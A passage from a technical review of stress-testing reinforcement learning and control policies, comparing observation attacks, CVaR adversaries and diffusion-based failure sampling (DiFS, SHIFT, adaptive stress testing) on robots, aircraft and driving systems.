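Finally, the tester should choose a steering signal and how strongly to apply it. For a search for falls, a network that predicts the chance of a fall within the next second or two would be a better guide than ten steps of reward. It could also help choose the starting states, which Foffano and colleagues draw at random. And α no longer needs to be fixed. A tester can begin with mild steering, say α = 0.5, and lower α until failures appear, which shows roughly how far the model's trajectories have to depart from normal before the policy fails. If an unguided batch of the same size contains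 nearly as many failures, the steering has added little.

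## How does this differ from perturbing what the policy observes at each step?

An observation attack feeds the policy false inputs and leaves the physical situation alone. Trajectory generation changes what happens to the agent, while the policy still receives correct inputs. A policy can withstand one of these tests and fail the other. Under an observation attack, a hopper whose torso leans by 0.15 radians might receive a reading of 0.05 and correct its balance too little. In a generated adversarial trajectory, the hopper would receive the right reading, but its foot might slip.

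### The state-adversarial decision process

The standard formal model of observation attacks comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. It extends the Markov decision process, the usual description of an environment in reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving from one state to the next. The extended version, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, adds a function ν that turns each true state into a false one:

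$$\hat s_t = \nu(s_t) \in B(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The policy π acts on the false state $\hat s_t$, but the next state follows from the true state. The attacker can therefore do harm only by changing the policy's actions. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), which trains policies against such attackers, also attributes any loss to poor actions, because the dynamics and rewards stay the same.

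The set $B(s)$ limits how false the input can be. It usually contains every input in which no single number is off by more than ε:

$$B_\varepsilon(s) = \{\hat s : \lVert \hat s - s \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

This limit applies afresh at every step. An attacker that uses the full ε now has the full ε again at the next step.

For a fixed policy, the lowest expected return that any such attacker can cause from state $s$ satisfies

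$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

For each permitted false input, the right-hand side computes which actions the policy would take and adds the immediate reward to the value of the actual next state. Since $V$ appears on both sides, the best false input at the current step depends on the false inputs still to come. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeating this calculation from any starting guess converges to the worst case.

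Good policies are harder to find when observations are perturbed. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which an attacker misreports the states and reduces the reward of the policy that is best without an attack to zero, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected. They also show that, among policies that use only the current observation, sometimes none does best from every state.

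### From gradients to learned attackers

The first attacks targeted networks that play Atari games and used a method from image classification. The attacker calculates how the policy's output depends on each pixel, then shifts every pixel by ε in the harmful direction. Later versions use projected gradient descent, which takes several smaller steps and moves the result back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) applies this method while the robot operates, starting a new optimisation at each time step. Such an attack is optimised to do the most damage to the current action, without accounting for the rest of the run.

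Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained an attacker to plan ahead. A frozen policy can be treated as part of the attacker's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train the attacker. The attacker receives the true state, outputs a perturbation, and earns the negative of the agent's reward. It needs no access to the policy's internals.

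They tried this on policies trained by reinforcement learning to control two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. The strongest earlier attack stopped the robots, which reduced their reward to less than a tenth of normal. The learned attacker made them run backwards, which gave them a large negative reward.

The same paper shows that the weakness doesn't come only from neural networks. In a small grid world, an exactly calculated optimal policy reached its goal easily, but an attacker that could misreport the agent's position by one square repeatedly made the agent walk into a trap.

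### A budget for the whole run

The adversary behind CVaR can plan ahead too, but its cap of 1/α has to last for the whole run. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, work out what the cap permits from one time step to the next. Their adversary multiplies each transition probability by a factor δ, and along every possible trajectory the product of the factors must satisfy

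$$\delta_1(s_1 \mid s_0)\,\delta_2(s_2 \mid s_1)\cdots\delta_T(s_T \mid s_{T-1}) \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

They prove that the worst average result this adversary can cause is exactly the CVaR at level α.

Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of slipping at each of ten steps, and α = 0.1, so the adversary can make any run at most 10 times more likely. Making one slip certain uses that whole factor of 10, so the adversary must leave the rest of the run unchanged. Making two slips certain would require a factor of 100. An adversary with a new factor of 10 at every step could make the robot slip all ten times, which would normally happen once in ten billion runs. Chow and colleagues describe such per-step limits as very conservative because they allow the worst outcome at every step.

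*ACReL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) turned this result into a game between a policy and a trained adversary. The adversary starts with a budget of 1/α. After each step, the program divides the remaining budget by the factor by which the adversary changed the probability of what happened. Suppose the budget is 10 and the adversary raises the chance of a slip from 10% to 50%. If the robot slips, the budget falls to 2. If it stays upright, the budget rises to 18, because the adversary had made that outcome less likely. At the game's equilibrium, the policy has the best CVaR.

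Since this adversary only reweights runs that could already happen, it can't change anything after the start of a run if the simulator and policy are both deterministic. An observation attacker can still do plenty of harm in that case.

The diffusion sampler that Foffano and colleagues built also has a single KL-divergence budget for the whole generated segment. Each denoising step covers all ten time steps, so the sampler can concentrate its adversarial changes on a single moment.

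### The two tests compared

| | Observation attack | Low-return trajectory generation |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The policy's inputs | The states that follow its actions |
| Usual limit | At most ε, renewed at every step | One budget for the whole segment |
| Planning ahead | Only if the attacker learns to | Yes, as far as the segment extends |
| Real threat | Tampered or faulty sensors | Bad luck, or physics that differ from the model |

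Zhang and colleagues illustrate the threat from wrong sensor readings with a car that plans its route from a wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. For differences in physical properties such as mass and length, they recommend a different model, in which the transition probabilities change.

The two approaches always differ in what they change, but their other differences don't hold in every case. Some adversaries alter the dynamics one step at a time. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes trained adversaries that apply forces to the agent or shift physical parameters according to the current state. Some observation attacks also have a limit that applies to the whole run.

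The difference is also visible in the probability of a trajectory, which combines the policy's choices with the environment's responses:

$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

An observation attack replaces $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ with $\pi(a_t \mid \hat s_t)$, whereas the sampler tries to keep the policy's choices and change how the environment responds to them. An observation attack can therefore produce runs that the CVaR adversary cannot produce at any α. For example, if a car's policy never accelerates toward a pedestrian it has detected, no reweighting of its normal runs will contain that action, but a false camera image can cause it immediately.

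### One small system under both limits

A system with a single number as its state shows how differently the two limits behave. Let $x$ be a cart's distance from a centre line. At each step, a fixed rule measures $x$ and moves the cart halfway back, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 pushes it off again:

$$x' = x + a + \text{noise}, \qquad a = -0.5 \times \text{observed } x$$

The cart starts on the line and makes ten steps.

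First, an attacker could falsify each measurement by up to 0.1. One false measurement shifts the next position by at most 0.05, and every later step halves the remaining effect. If all ten errors push the same way, the final position moves by at most 0.05 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or just under 0.1.

Suppose instead that the measurements are correct and an adversary shifts the mean of the noise. A shift of $m$ uses $m^2/(2 \times 0.1^2)$ nats, and the limit for all shifts together is log 10, or 2.30 nats. A shift at the last step has its full effect on the final position, and the effect halves with each step further back. The best plan makes each shift proportional to its effect, so the shifts are 0.186 at the last step, 0.093 at the one before, 0.046 before that, and so on. Together they move the mean final position by 0.25. Because the nats used grow with the square of the shift, the last step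 uses three quarters of the total.

The observation attacker has no such choice to make, since any error it doesn't use at one step is no help at the next.

It would be wrong to conclude that the noise adversary is always the more dangerous of the two. The comparison depends on how strongly the rule reacts to its measurements:

| Correction, as a multiple of observed x | Shift from measurement errors of up to 0.1 | Shift from a noise budget of 2.30 nats |
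|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

A rule that ignores its sensor is immune to false measurements but drifts with the noise. A rule that overcorrects by half handles noise exactly as well as the original rule but is three times as sensitive to false measurements. A tester therefore can't predict how well a rule handles one from how well it handles the other without knowing how the rule works.

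The comparison also depends on the amount of noise. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, the same 2.30 nats would move the original rule's final position by only 0.025, while false measurements would still move it by 0.1, because nats measure how unusual a disturbance is relative to normal noise and ε is the size of the measurement error itself.

The comparison also depends on run length. The full measurement attack has the same effect on the cart's position as a noise shift that uses 0.125 nats per step. The noise adversary could reproduce this effect for ten steps, using 1.25 nats, but 19 steps would exceed its budget of 2.30 nats. In a run of 1,000 steps, false measurements could keep the cart about 0.1 off the line almost throughout, whereas the noise adversary's full budget could shift the cart's average position by only about 0.014.

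### A diffusion model that falsifies observations

A test can use a diffusion model without being a trajectory test. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, which uses a diffusion model to generate false camera images one time step at a time.

Sun and colleagues wanted an attack that was not bound by the ε limit. Small changes to many pixels rarely alter what an image shows. A pedestrian remains visible under the noise, and a defence that cleans up the image can recover the original. Their method, SHIFT, instead generates a new image in which, for example, the pedestrian is missing.

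The diffusion model first learns to generate the next image from the previous four time steps of normal play. During an attack, the program steers each denoising step in two ways:

- It moves the image toward one that will cause the policy to choose a bad action. The guide is the gradient of $-\log Q(s_t, \pi(\hat s_t))$, where $Q$ is the expected return of taking that action in the *true* state.
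- It moves the image toward those that a second network, trained on normal images, can reconstruct accurately. This keeps the result realistic.

SHIFT steers the diffusion model much like the low-return guidance of Foffano and colleagues, but applies the steering to a single image. The game or driving simulator then computes what actually happens. A crash under SHIFT therefore always occurs in the simulator, however odd the false image, whereas a fall in a generated trajectory may exist only in the diffusion model's output.

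SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each image from the true history, so most of the scene stays accurate. SHIFT-I continues from the false images it has already shown, which together form an imaginary run. For example, SHIFT-I can show a car that has already passed a crossing when the real car is still approaching it.

The main tests used deep Q-networks, policies trained by reinforcement learning to predict the return of each action and take the best. In Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, the undefended policy scored 34.1 without an attack. This fell to 1.2 under SHIFT-O and 12.2 under SHIFT-I. A policy with its own diffusion model for cleaning up images was harder to fool:

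| Attack on the defended Freeway policy | Score | Steps at which the attack changed the action |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, ε = 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

When Sun and colleagues limited SHIFT-O to attacking a quarter of the time steps, the defended policy scored 28.0, barely worse than under the gradient attack on every step. SHIFT-I reduced the score to 7.4 under the same nominal limit, but the comparison overstates its advantage because the limit counts only the images steered toward bad actions. Between attacks, SHIFT-O shows the policy true images, while SHIFT-I keeps showing generated ones so that its imaginary run stays consistent.

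Without ε, the attack needs some other limit on the images it can show the policy. Sun and colleagues argue that a false image should change the meaning of the scene, fit the images before it and stay close to the truth, and that no current attack does all three. SHIFT-O can make a pedestrian vanish between one image and the next, which a sensitive detector might flag, while SHIFT-I can be exposed by a single true image.

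### Attacks that depend on earlier steps

Real sensor faults often persist or grow, so several recent attacks connect the false inputs at successive steps. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, limit how much the perturbation $p_t$ can change from one step to the next:

$$\lVert p_t - p_{t-1} \rVert \le \bar\varepsilon_t, \qquad \bar\varepsilon_t = \bar\varepsilon_{t-1} + \kappa \lVert p_{t-1} \rVert$$

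κ is a number between 0 and 1, and each perturbation must also stay within the ordinary ε. The allowance $\bar\varepsilon_t$ can only grow. Two perturbations within ε of the truth never differ by more than 2ε, so the extra rule has no effect once the allowance reaches 2ε. If κ is 0.5 and the perturbations are as large as possible, that takes about four steps.

Xu and colleagues tested policies trained with reinforcement learning to move simulated balls and cars while keeping a safety cost low. On the Ball-Run task, the coupled attack raised the undefended policy's cost to 241.5, compared with 10.6 for an uncoupled attack designed to maximise cost. On Car-Run, the cost was higher under the uncoupled attack (282) than under the coupled one (30.8).

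An attacker free to choose any perturbation within ε at every step could copy the coupled attack exactly, so the best uncoupled attack must do at least as much harm. The uncoupled attack in the Ball-Run comparison was evidently far from the best, and the result can't mean that coupling makes an attacker inherently stronger.

A weak comparison may also explain part of the results in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's attacker uses a transformer, a network designed for sequences, to choose each perturbation based on earlier ones. It was tested on the Atari game Breakout against a policy trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy normally scored 427 points. The new attack reduced this to 7, and a one-step gradient attack reduced it to 41. PA-AD, an older attacker trained by reinforcement learning,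 did worse than the one-step attack, reducing the score only to 66, even though such attackers are supposed to plan ahead.

An observation attack can also have a budget for the whole run. *STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) attacks a simulated car by replacing either its camera image or its speed and route data with the reading from ten steps earlier. Each reading is genuine, but the two inputs come from different moments. The attacker can do this at most 30 times in a drive of up to 50 steps, and it learns when to attack and which input to delay.

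Delaying the readings of a PPO driving policy raised its collision rate from 6.8% to 35.6%, while a learned attacker that adds bounded noise raised it to 16.8%. Against a policy designed to withstand the worst observation errors, the noise attacker caused more collisions than delays did (32.2% of drives versus 18.6%). So even between these two kinds of observation attack, robustness to one is a poor guide to robustness to the other.

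### Estimating the worst case from recorded runs

Training an attacker normally requires many new runs. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, estimate the harm an attacker could do from runs that the policy has already made. Their method, Advis, works as follows:

1. For each recorded state, it calculates bounds on what the policy could output if its input were off by up to ε.
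2. Within those bounds, it makes actions that turned out better than usual as unlikely as possible, and worse ones as likely as possible. This gives a worst-case policy $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$.
3. It weights each recorded run by how much more or less likely the worst-case policy would be to take the same actions.

The weight of a run and the estimated worst-case return are

$$w(\tau) = \prod_t \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\tau_i)\, Z(\tau_i)$$

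Like the CVaR adversary, Advis produces a poor average return by giving some whole trajectories more weight than others. But its weights depend only on how the policy responds to false inputs, because the environment's probabilities cancel out. The weights also lack the CVaR adversary's cap of 1/α, so they can become extreme. If the worst-case policy were 5% more likely to take the recorded action at every step, a 100-step run would have a weight of about 131. If it were 5% less likely, the weight would be about 0.006.

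Andam and colleagues reduce this problem by using short stretches of each run, lower-variance estimators and an ε that starts small and grows during training. A more basic limit remains, because reweighting recorded runs won't reveal a kind of disaster that none of them contains, even if a false input would lead the policy into it.

The estimate is meant to help train more robust policies. On the hopper, PPO policies trained with Advis earned returns of 2,600 without an attack and 1,569 under the strongest attack. The next most robust method earned 3,555 and 1,129, so Advis did better in the worst case but considerably worse without an attack. On HalfCheetah, its worst result was 4,111, only slightly above the nearest alternative's 4,028. Another method had the highest return there without an attack, 5,666, but fell to −89 under attack.

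Andam and colleagues found these worst cases by testing each policy against 2,328 learned attackers, while earlier studies typically used between 30 and 200. They also ran 432 versions of PA-AD, each with different training settings, against policies trained by six methods. The settings that produced the strongest attackers against one method had little overlap with those that worked best against another. A tester who reuses attack settings from an earlier paper may therefore conclude that a policy is robust when the attacker is badly tuned. Poor tuning could also explain why PA-AD did so poorly on Breakout.

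## What changes if the model generates disturbances and a simulator produces the trajectory?

If the diffusion model generates only the disturbances and a simulator computes the resulting trajectory, every failure the search finds has already happened in the simulator. For the hopper, a tester could have the model generate a series of pushes on the torso, one per time step, and run the policy in MuJoCo to see whether the hopper falls. But the tester needs a simulator and a stated probability for every disturbance, and the search can find only the failures that those disturbances can cause.

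### Trajectories that cannot happen

A model that generates states directly can generate impossible ones. *DDAT* (2025), a paper on diffusion models for robot planning, points out that generated states are not guaranteed to obey the robot's dynamics. A generated sequence of actions or disturbances always leads to possible states, because the real dynamics produce those states.

*Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) describes a method that plans long routes through a maze for a simulated four-legged robot by joining short generated trajectories. In one nine-piece route, most of the plan was valid, but one piece went straight through the walls.

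Choosing trajectories by their score can make this worse. Some planners generate many candidate trajectories and act on the one with the highest predicted value. According to *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026), that trajectory may begin with a step the robot can't carry out, because the score doesn't measure whether the step is possible. A search for low-return trajectories has the same weakness.

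Simulators contain errors too, so a fall in MuJoCo may still not happen on a real robot.

### The failure distribution

Let $x$ be a full sequence of disturbances for one run, with nominal probability density $p(x)$, and let $f(x)$ be the trajectory that the simulator produces from it. A score ρ measures how close the run came to failure, such as the smallest distance between two cars. Papers call this score the robustness of the run, and a low score is bad. The run fails if the score is at or below a threshold $r_{\text{fail}}$. The failure distribution is the nominal distribution restricted to the sequences that fail:

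$$p^\star(x) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[\rho(f(x)) \le r_{\text{fail}}]\; p(x)}{P(\text{fail})}$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The CVaR adversary's distribution has the same form, but with the worst fraction α of trajectories instead of the failures.

A toy problem with only two disturbances shows what this distribution looks like. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, introduced it, and later papers reuse it. Both disturbances have a standard normal distribution, and a failure occurs when the first is at least 3 in either direction and the second is at least 3. A standard normal number exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135, so

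$$P(\text{fail}) = (2 \times 0.00135) \times 0.00135 \approx 3.6 \times 10^{-6}$$

The failures lie in two separate, equally likely corners. A search for the lowest score would never finish, because the score keeps falling as the disturbances grow. A search for the most likely failure would end at the tip of one corner, where both disturbances are exactly 3 in size, and might never reach the other corner. Samples from the failure distribution cover both corners and exceed each limit by 0.28 on average.

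The most likely failure becomes a stranger thing as the number of disturbances grows. Suppose a run has 400 independent normal disturbances. The most likely failing sequence contains only the noise needed to cause the failure and is zero everywhere else. Real runs are never that quiet. A typical sequence of 400 standard normal numbers has a density about $e^{200}$ times lower than the all-zero sequence, yet practically every run looks like the typical one. The single most likely failure can still be a useful summary of what goes wrong, but a tester who wants to know what failures usually look like needs samples from the distribution. (Those samples don't show how often the policy fails, which requires a separate estimate.)

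### Two older search methods

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe why likelihood matters: a tester can almost always cause a crash by having an oncoming car swerve into the lane at the last moment, but such a crash says little about the system under test. Their method uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses a disturbance $x_t$ at each step, given the simulator's state $s_t$. The adversary's reward is

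- $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ at each step, so that unlikely disturbances are costly;
- a fixed bonus at the end if the system has failed;
- minus the distance by which the run missed failure, if it has not.

Adding up the logarithms gives the log probability of the whole sequence. If the bonus is large enough, the adversary does best by choosing the most likely sequence that causes a failure.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. They had only a compiled version of the software and couldn't read its internal state. They therefore searched over seeds for the simulator's random number generator, and returned to an earlier point in a run by replaying the same seeds.

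The cross-entropy method keeps a simple probability distribution over disturbances, often a Gaussian. It repeatedly draws samples, gives more weight to those closest to failure and refits the distribution to them, aiming to minimise the KL divergence from the failure distribution. This is very fast, but a single Gaussian can't represent the toy problem's two corners without also putting much of its probability on the safe region between them.

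### Diffusion-based Failure Sampling, step by step

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the simple distribution with a diffusion model. Their method, DiFS, trains the model to generate disturbance sequences that lead to a requested score. The denoising network takes that score as an extra input, so the sampler needs no gradient from a return model, the policy or the simulator.

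Training begins without any examples of failure. In the main experiments, the program

1. draws 10,000 disturbance sequences from the nominal distribution, runs them in the simulator and records their scores;
2. trains the diffusion model on these sequences and scores, and sets a threshold at the median score;
3. picks target scores at random between the failure score and the threshold, and generates a new sequence for each target;
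4. runs the new sequences in the simulator and records the scores they actually achieve;
5. retrains the model on every sequence so far, old or new, that scored at or below the threshold;
6. lowers the threshold to the median of the new scores, and returns to step 3 unless the threshold has reached the failure score.

For the hardest problem, an aircraft autopilot, the threshold was the 30th percentile instead of the median.

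The random targets in step 3 are a compromise. Requesting only failures from the start would leave the model with little or no data to base them on, while requesting only scores already in the training data would make progress slow. Keeping the better half of ordinary random samples in each round would take about 18 rounds to reach a probability of 3.6 in a million. On the toy problem, DiFS took four rounds on average. A version without the requested score as an input took eight, and its final samples were only slightly worse.

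From the second round on, the training data come from the diffusion model instead of the nominal distribution, and the program doesn't reweight them. If the model were perfect, reweighting would be unnecessary. Requesting more low scores would change how many sequences the data contain at each score, but sequences with the same score would still appear in their natural proportions. A real model makes errors, and later rounds train on its output, so an early bias toward one kind of failure could grow. Only a comparison with failures found by random sampling can show whether this has happened.

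### Measuring whether the failures are the right ones

Such a comparison needs a way to measure how well one set of samples matches another. Delecki and colleagues used two measures that Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, developed for generated images. Around each of $N$ real failures $X_i$, draw a sphere $B_i$ that just reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other real failures. The spheres are small where failures are common and large where they are rare. For $M$ generated samples $Y_j$,

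$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[Y_j \in B_i], \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\text{some } Y_j \in B_i]$$

Density is high when the generated samples lie where real failures are common, and it can exceed 1. Coverage is the share of real failures with at least one generated sample nearby. With $k = 5$, the value Delecki and colleagues used, a perfect generator would score 1 on density and about 0.97 on coverage.

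The third measure, failure rate, is the share of generated sequences that cause a failure in the simulator. The lower it is, the more simulation a tester wastes on safe runs.

None of these measures is a complete check. Coverage, for example, counts a real failure as covered whether it has one generated neighbour or a hundred, so it doesn't show whether the proportions are right. *Position* (2025), a critique of such measures, ran simple sanity checks on the existing ones and found that each failed many of the checks, so small differences in density or coverage mean little.

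### Five test problems

Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS on the toy problem and four simulated control systems:

| Problem | Controller | What the disturbances change | Disturbances per run | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | None | The two numbers themselves | 2 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Inverted pendulum | Simple feedback rule | Torque on the pendulum | 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Road intersection | Rule-based driver | Observed position and velocity of another car | 96 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
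| Lunar lander | Hand-written rules | Observed horizontal position and tilt | 400 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| F-16 aircraft | Automatic ground-collision avoidance | Observed orientation and rotation | 1,200 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The failure probabilities come from random sampling, except for the toy problem, where the table gives the calculated value. The paper's own table lists 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ for it, from ten million samples. This is probably a misprint for 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, which would mean 35 failures instead of 350. Calculating from the Gaussian tails gives about 36 expected failures, and Sinha and colleagues also give a probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶.

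In three of the five problems, the disturbances are false observations, as in an observation attack, except that large errors are unlikely rather than forbidden.

The lunar lander fails if it touches down outside the landing pad. This is so rare that random sampling took two billion runs, or 520 days of computing on a single processor core, to collect about a thousand examples. DiFS had a budget of 100,000 runs, in which random sampling would most likely have found no failures at all. The results for the lander and the F-16 were:

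| Problem | Method | Failure rate | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| | Cross-entropy method | 0 | – | – |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| F-16 | DiFS | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| | Cross-entropy method | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.002 |

Adaptive stress testing made the lander fail more often than any other method did. Nine in ten of its runs missed the pad, but those runs resembled only 3% of the real failures. The lander can drift off the pad to either side, so a method that found every failure on one side would cover roughly half of the real failures. Adaptive stress testing evidently produced almost the same bad landing over and over. An engineer who fixed that one failure might see the failure rate drop sharply and conclude that the controller was safe.

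The comparison is a little unfair to adaptive stress testing, which aims to find one likely failure rather than a representative set. It was also unreliable on the F-16, where its failure rate across five training runs averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.49, about as large as possible for that average. Some runs must have produced an adversary that nearly always caused a crash, and others one that almost never did.

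DiFS had the highest density and coverage on all five problems, and its samples helped explain the failures. On the lander, the samples formed two groups, one for each direction of drift, and each group corresponded to a roughly constant error in the observed position and tilt. But DiFS needed far more computing than the cross-entropy method, about 7.6 hours compared with 40 minutes on the F-16.

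### Using the method on a learned policy

People designed these four controllers by hand, so the experiments don't show how well DiFS works on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. But the procedure doesn't depend on how the controller works. The program submits disturbances to the simulator and receives a score, whether the controller is a neural network or a set of rules.

The policy has to be frozen, because otherwise its failures would change while the diffusion model was learning them. The method also assumes that the disturbances account for all the randomness in a run. If a policy picks its actions partly at random, the tester can switch that randomness off or treat it as another disturbance. The method is therefore easiest to use on deterministic policies, which are the hardest kind for PolyGRAD.

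Sinha and colleagues used the same set-up, with a different sampler, to test a neural network controller for MountainCar, a small reinforcement learning task in which a car must climb a hill. Other researchers had proved that the network would score above 90 from every starting position in a certain range if the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting velocity, which the proof didn't cover, the network missed that score about 16 times in a million runs.

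Failures may be harder to find when the policy is learned. A neural network can fail in small, scattered regions of the disturbance space with no near misses around them. DiFS relies on near misses to guide its threshold downward, and tests on hand-designed controllers cannot show how often a learned policy lacks them.

### Failures at an intersection

DiFS starts every run from the same state. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction by also giving the diffusion model the starting positions and velocities. They tested a car crossing a four-way intersection while a second car approached from one of the four roads. Both cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for choosing a car's acceleration, so this study also tested a hand-designed controller. The disturbances were errors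 in the measured position and velocity of the second car.

Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each road and compared the results with about 1,000 to 1,900 collisions per road, which they had collected in three weeks of random simulation on a computer cluster. They chose the noise level so that collisions would be frequent enough to study, and the failure rates below reflect that choice:

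| Second car comes from | Failure rate, random | Failure rate, diffusion / cross-entropy | Density, diffusion / cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion / cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.0000015 | 0.213 / 0 | 0.90 / – | 0.80 / – |
| North | 0.00076 | 0.005 / 0.013 | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.90 / 0.48 |
| West | 0.000022 | 0.009 / 0.007 | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.43 / 0.24 |
| East | 0.000093 | 0.016 / 0.014 | 0.89 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.38 |

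The cross-entropy method failed differently on each road. In the east, it generated too many collisions of two kinds that are rare in reality, and in the west it missed two common kinds. In the north, it concentrated on a fairly rare kind in the middle of the range and generated too few at the two extremes. In the south, where the real collisions are widely scattered, it found none. A Gaussian fits all of these patterns poorly because it has one peak and thins out evenly around it.

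In the south, the diffusion model made collisions about 147,000 times more frequent than random sampling did. In the north, it made them only six times more frequent, after 90 hours of training on a graphics processor. At its average speed, the cluster could run all 2.5 million of the northern random simulations in less than two hours. A tester with such a cluster who only wanted northern collisions would therefore have had no reason to train a diffusion model. In the west, the model clearly beat the cross-entropy method, but more than half of the real collisions had no generated sample nearby.

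A sequel, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025), compressed the 1,000 denoising steps into one so that a car could generate possible failures while driving. This cut the time to generate 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.28. In the north, failure rate and coverage again moved in opposite directions, with the failure rate rising from 0.5% to 2.3% and coverage falling from 0.90 to 0.20.

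### A commercial truck and the choice of noise

The controllers so far were simple research examples. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues applied both DiFS and adaptive stress testing to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. The planner chooses a path using a hierarchy of rules and then optimises it. In the simulated test, a car cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of the car's position.

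Random sampling caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. Adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of its 300 runs, and DiFS in about 3% (nine runs). But the noise in the DiFS collisions was about as likely as ordinary noise, while the average log density of the noise from adaptive stress testing was about 1,380 lower. Adaptive stress testing is designed to find the most likely failure, yet it found much less likely ones than DiFS did. Warner and colleagues could run only a limited search for good settings and had chosen a large penalty for runs without a collision, which probably trained the adversary to cause a crash however unlikely the noise required. They also found that the adversary added noise in a direction that did not contribute to the collision.

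Warner and colleagues classed five of the nine DiFS collisions as failures of the planner. They classed the other four as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically can. But the required braking typically exceeded that limit only about a quarter of a second before impact. Braking too late can make an avoidable collision unavoidable, so some of the four may also have been the planner's fault.

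All these results depend on the stated probability of the noise. Measuring a real sensor's errors is expensive, so Warner and colleagues instead specified a Gaussian error whose standard deviation grows with distance, from 1 metre at close range to 3 metres at 100 metres along the road. They argue that a truck whose sensor meets this specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one, because its errors will be no larger.

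That argument covers the size of the errors but not how long they last. The noise models in these studies draw an independent error at every time step, whereas a badly calibrated sensor can be wrong in the same direction for a whole drive. Suppose a collision requires an average error of one standard deviation over 20 steps. With independent errors, the probability is about 4 in a million. If a single error persists through all 20 steps, the probability is 16%. Independent noise therefore makes constant errors, like those that made the lunar lander miss its pad, look almost impossible. A tester can account for them by including in the list of disturbances an offset that stays fixed throughout the run and has its own stated probability.

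## What has guided diffusion found when it controls the traffic around a driving policy?

Guided diffusion has made every driving policy it was tested on crash more often, and in some tests the policy crashed in more than half of the runs. Many of these crashes may be weak evidence about the policy, though. In one study, the share of collisions that a careful driver would have avoided ranged from 7% to 89%, depending on the method that generated them.

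In these tests, the policy drives one car in a simulator, and a diffusion model, usually trained on recorded traffic, moves the cars around it. Guidance pushes one or more of those cars toward a collision, while penalties keep them on the road and away from each other. The disturbance is the other drivers' behaviour. Unlike the sensor noise in the truck test, it has no stated probability, so the tester relies on the traffic model to keep it plausible. The simulator computes each crash, so the crash isn't invented, as it can be in a learned video model. However, the manoeuvre that caused it may be one that no human driver would make.

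### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

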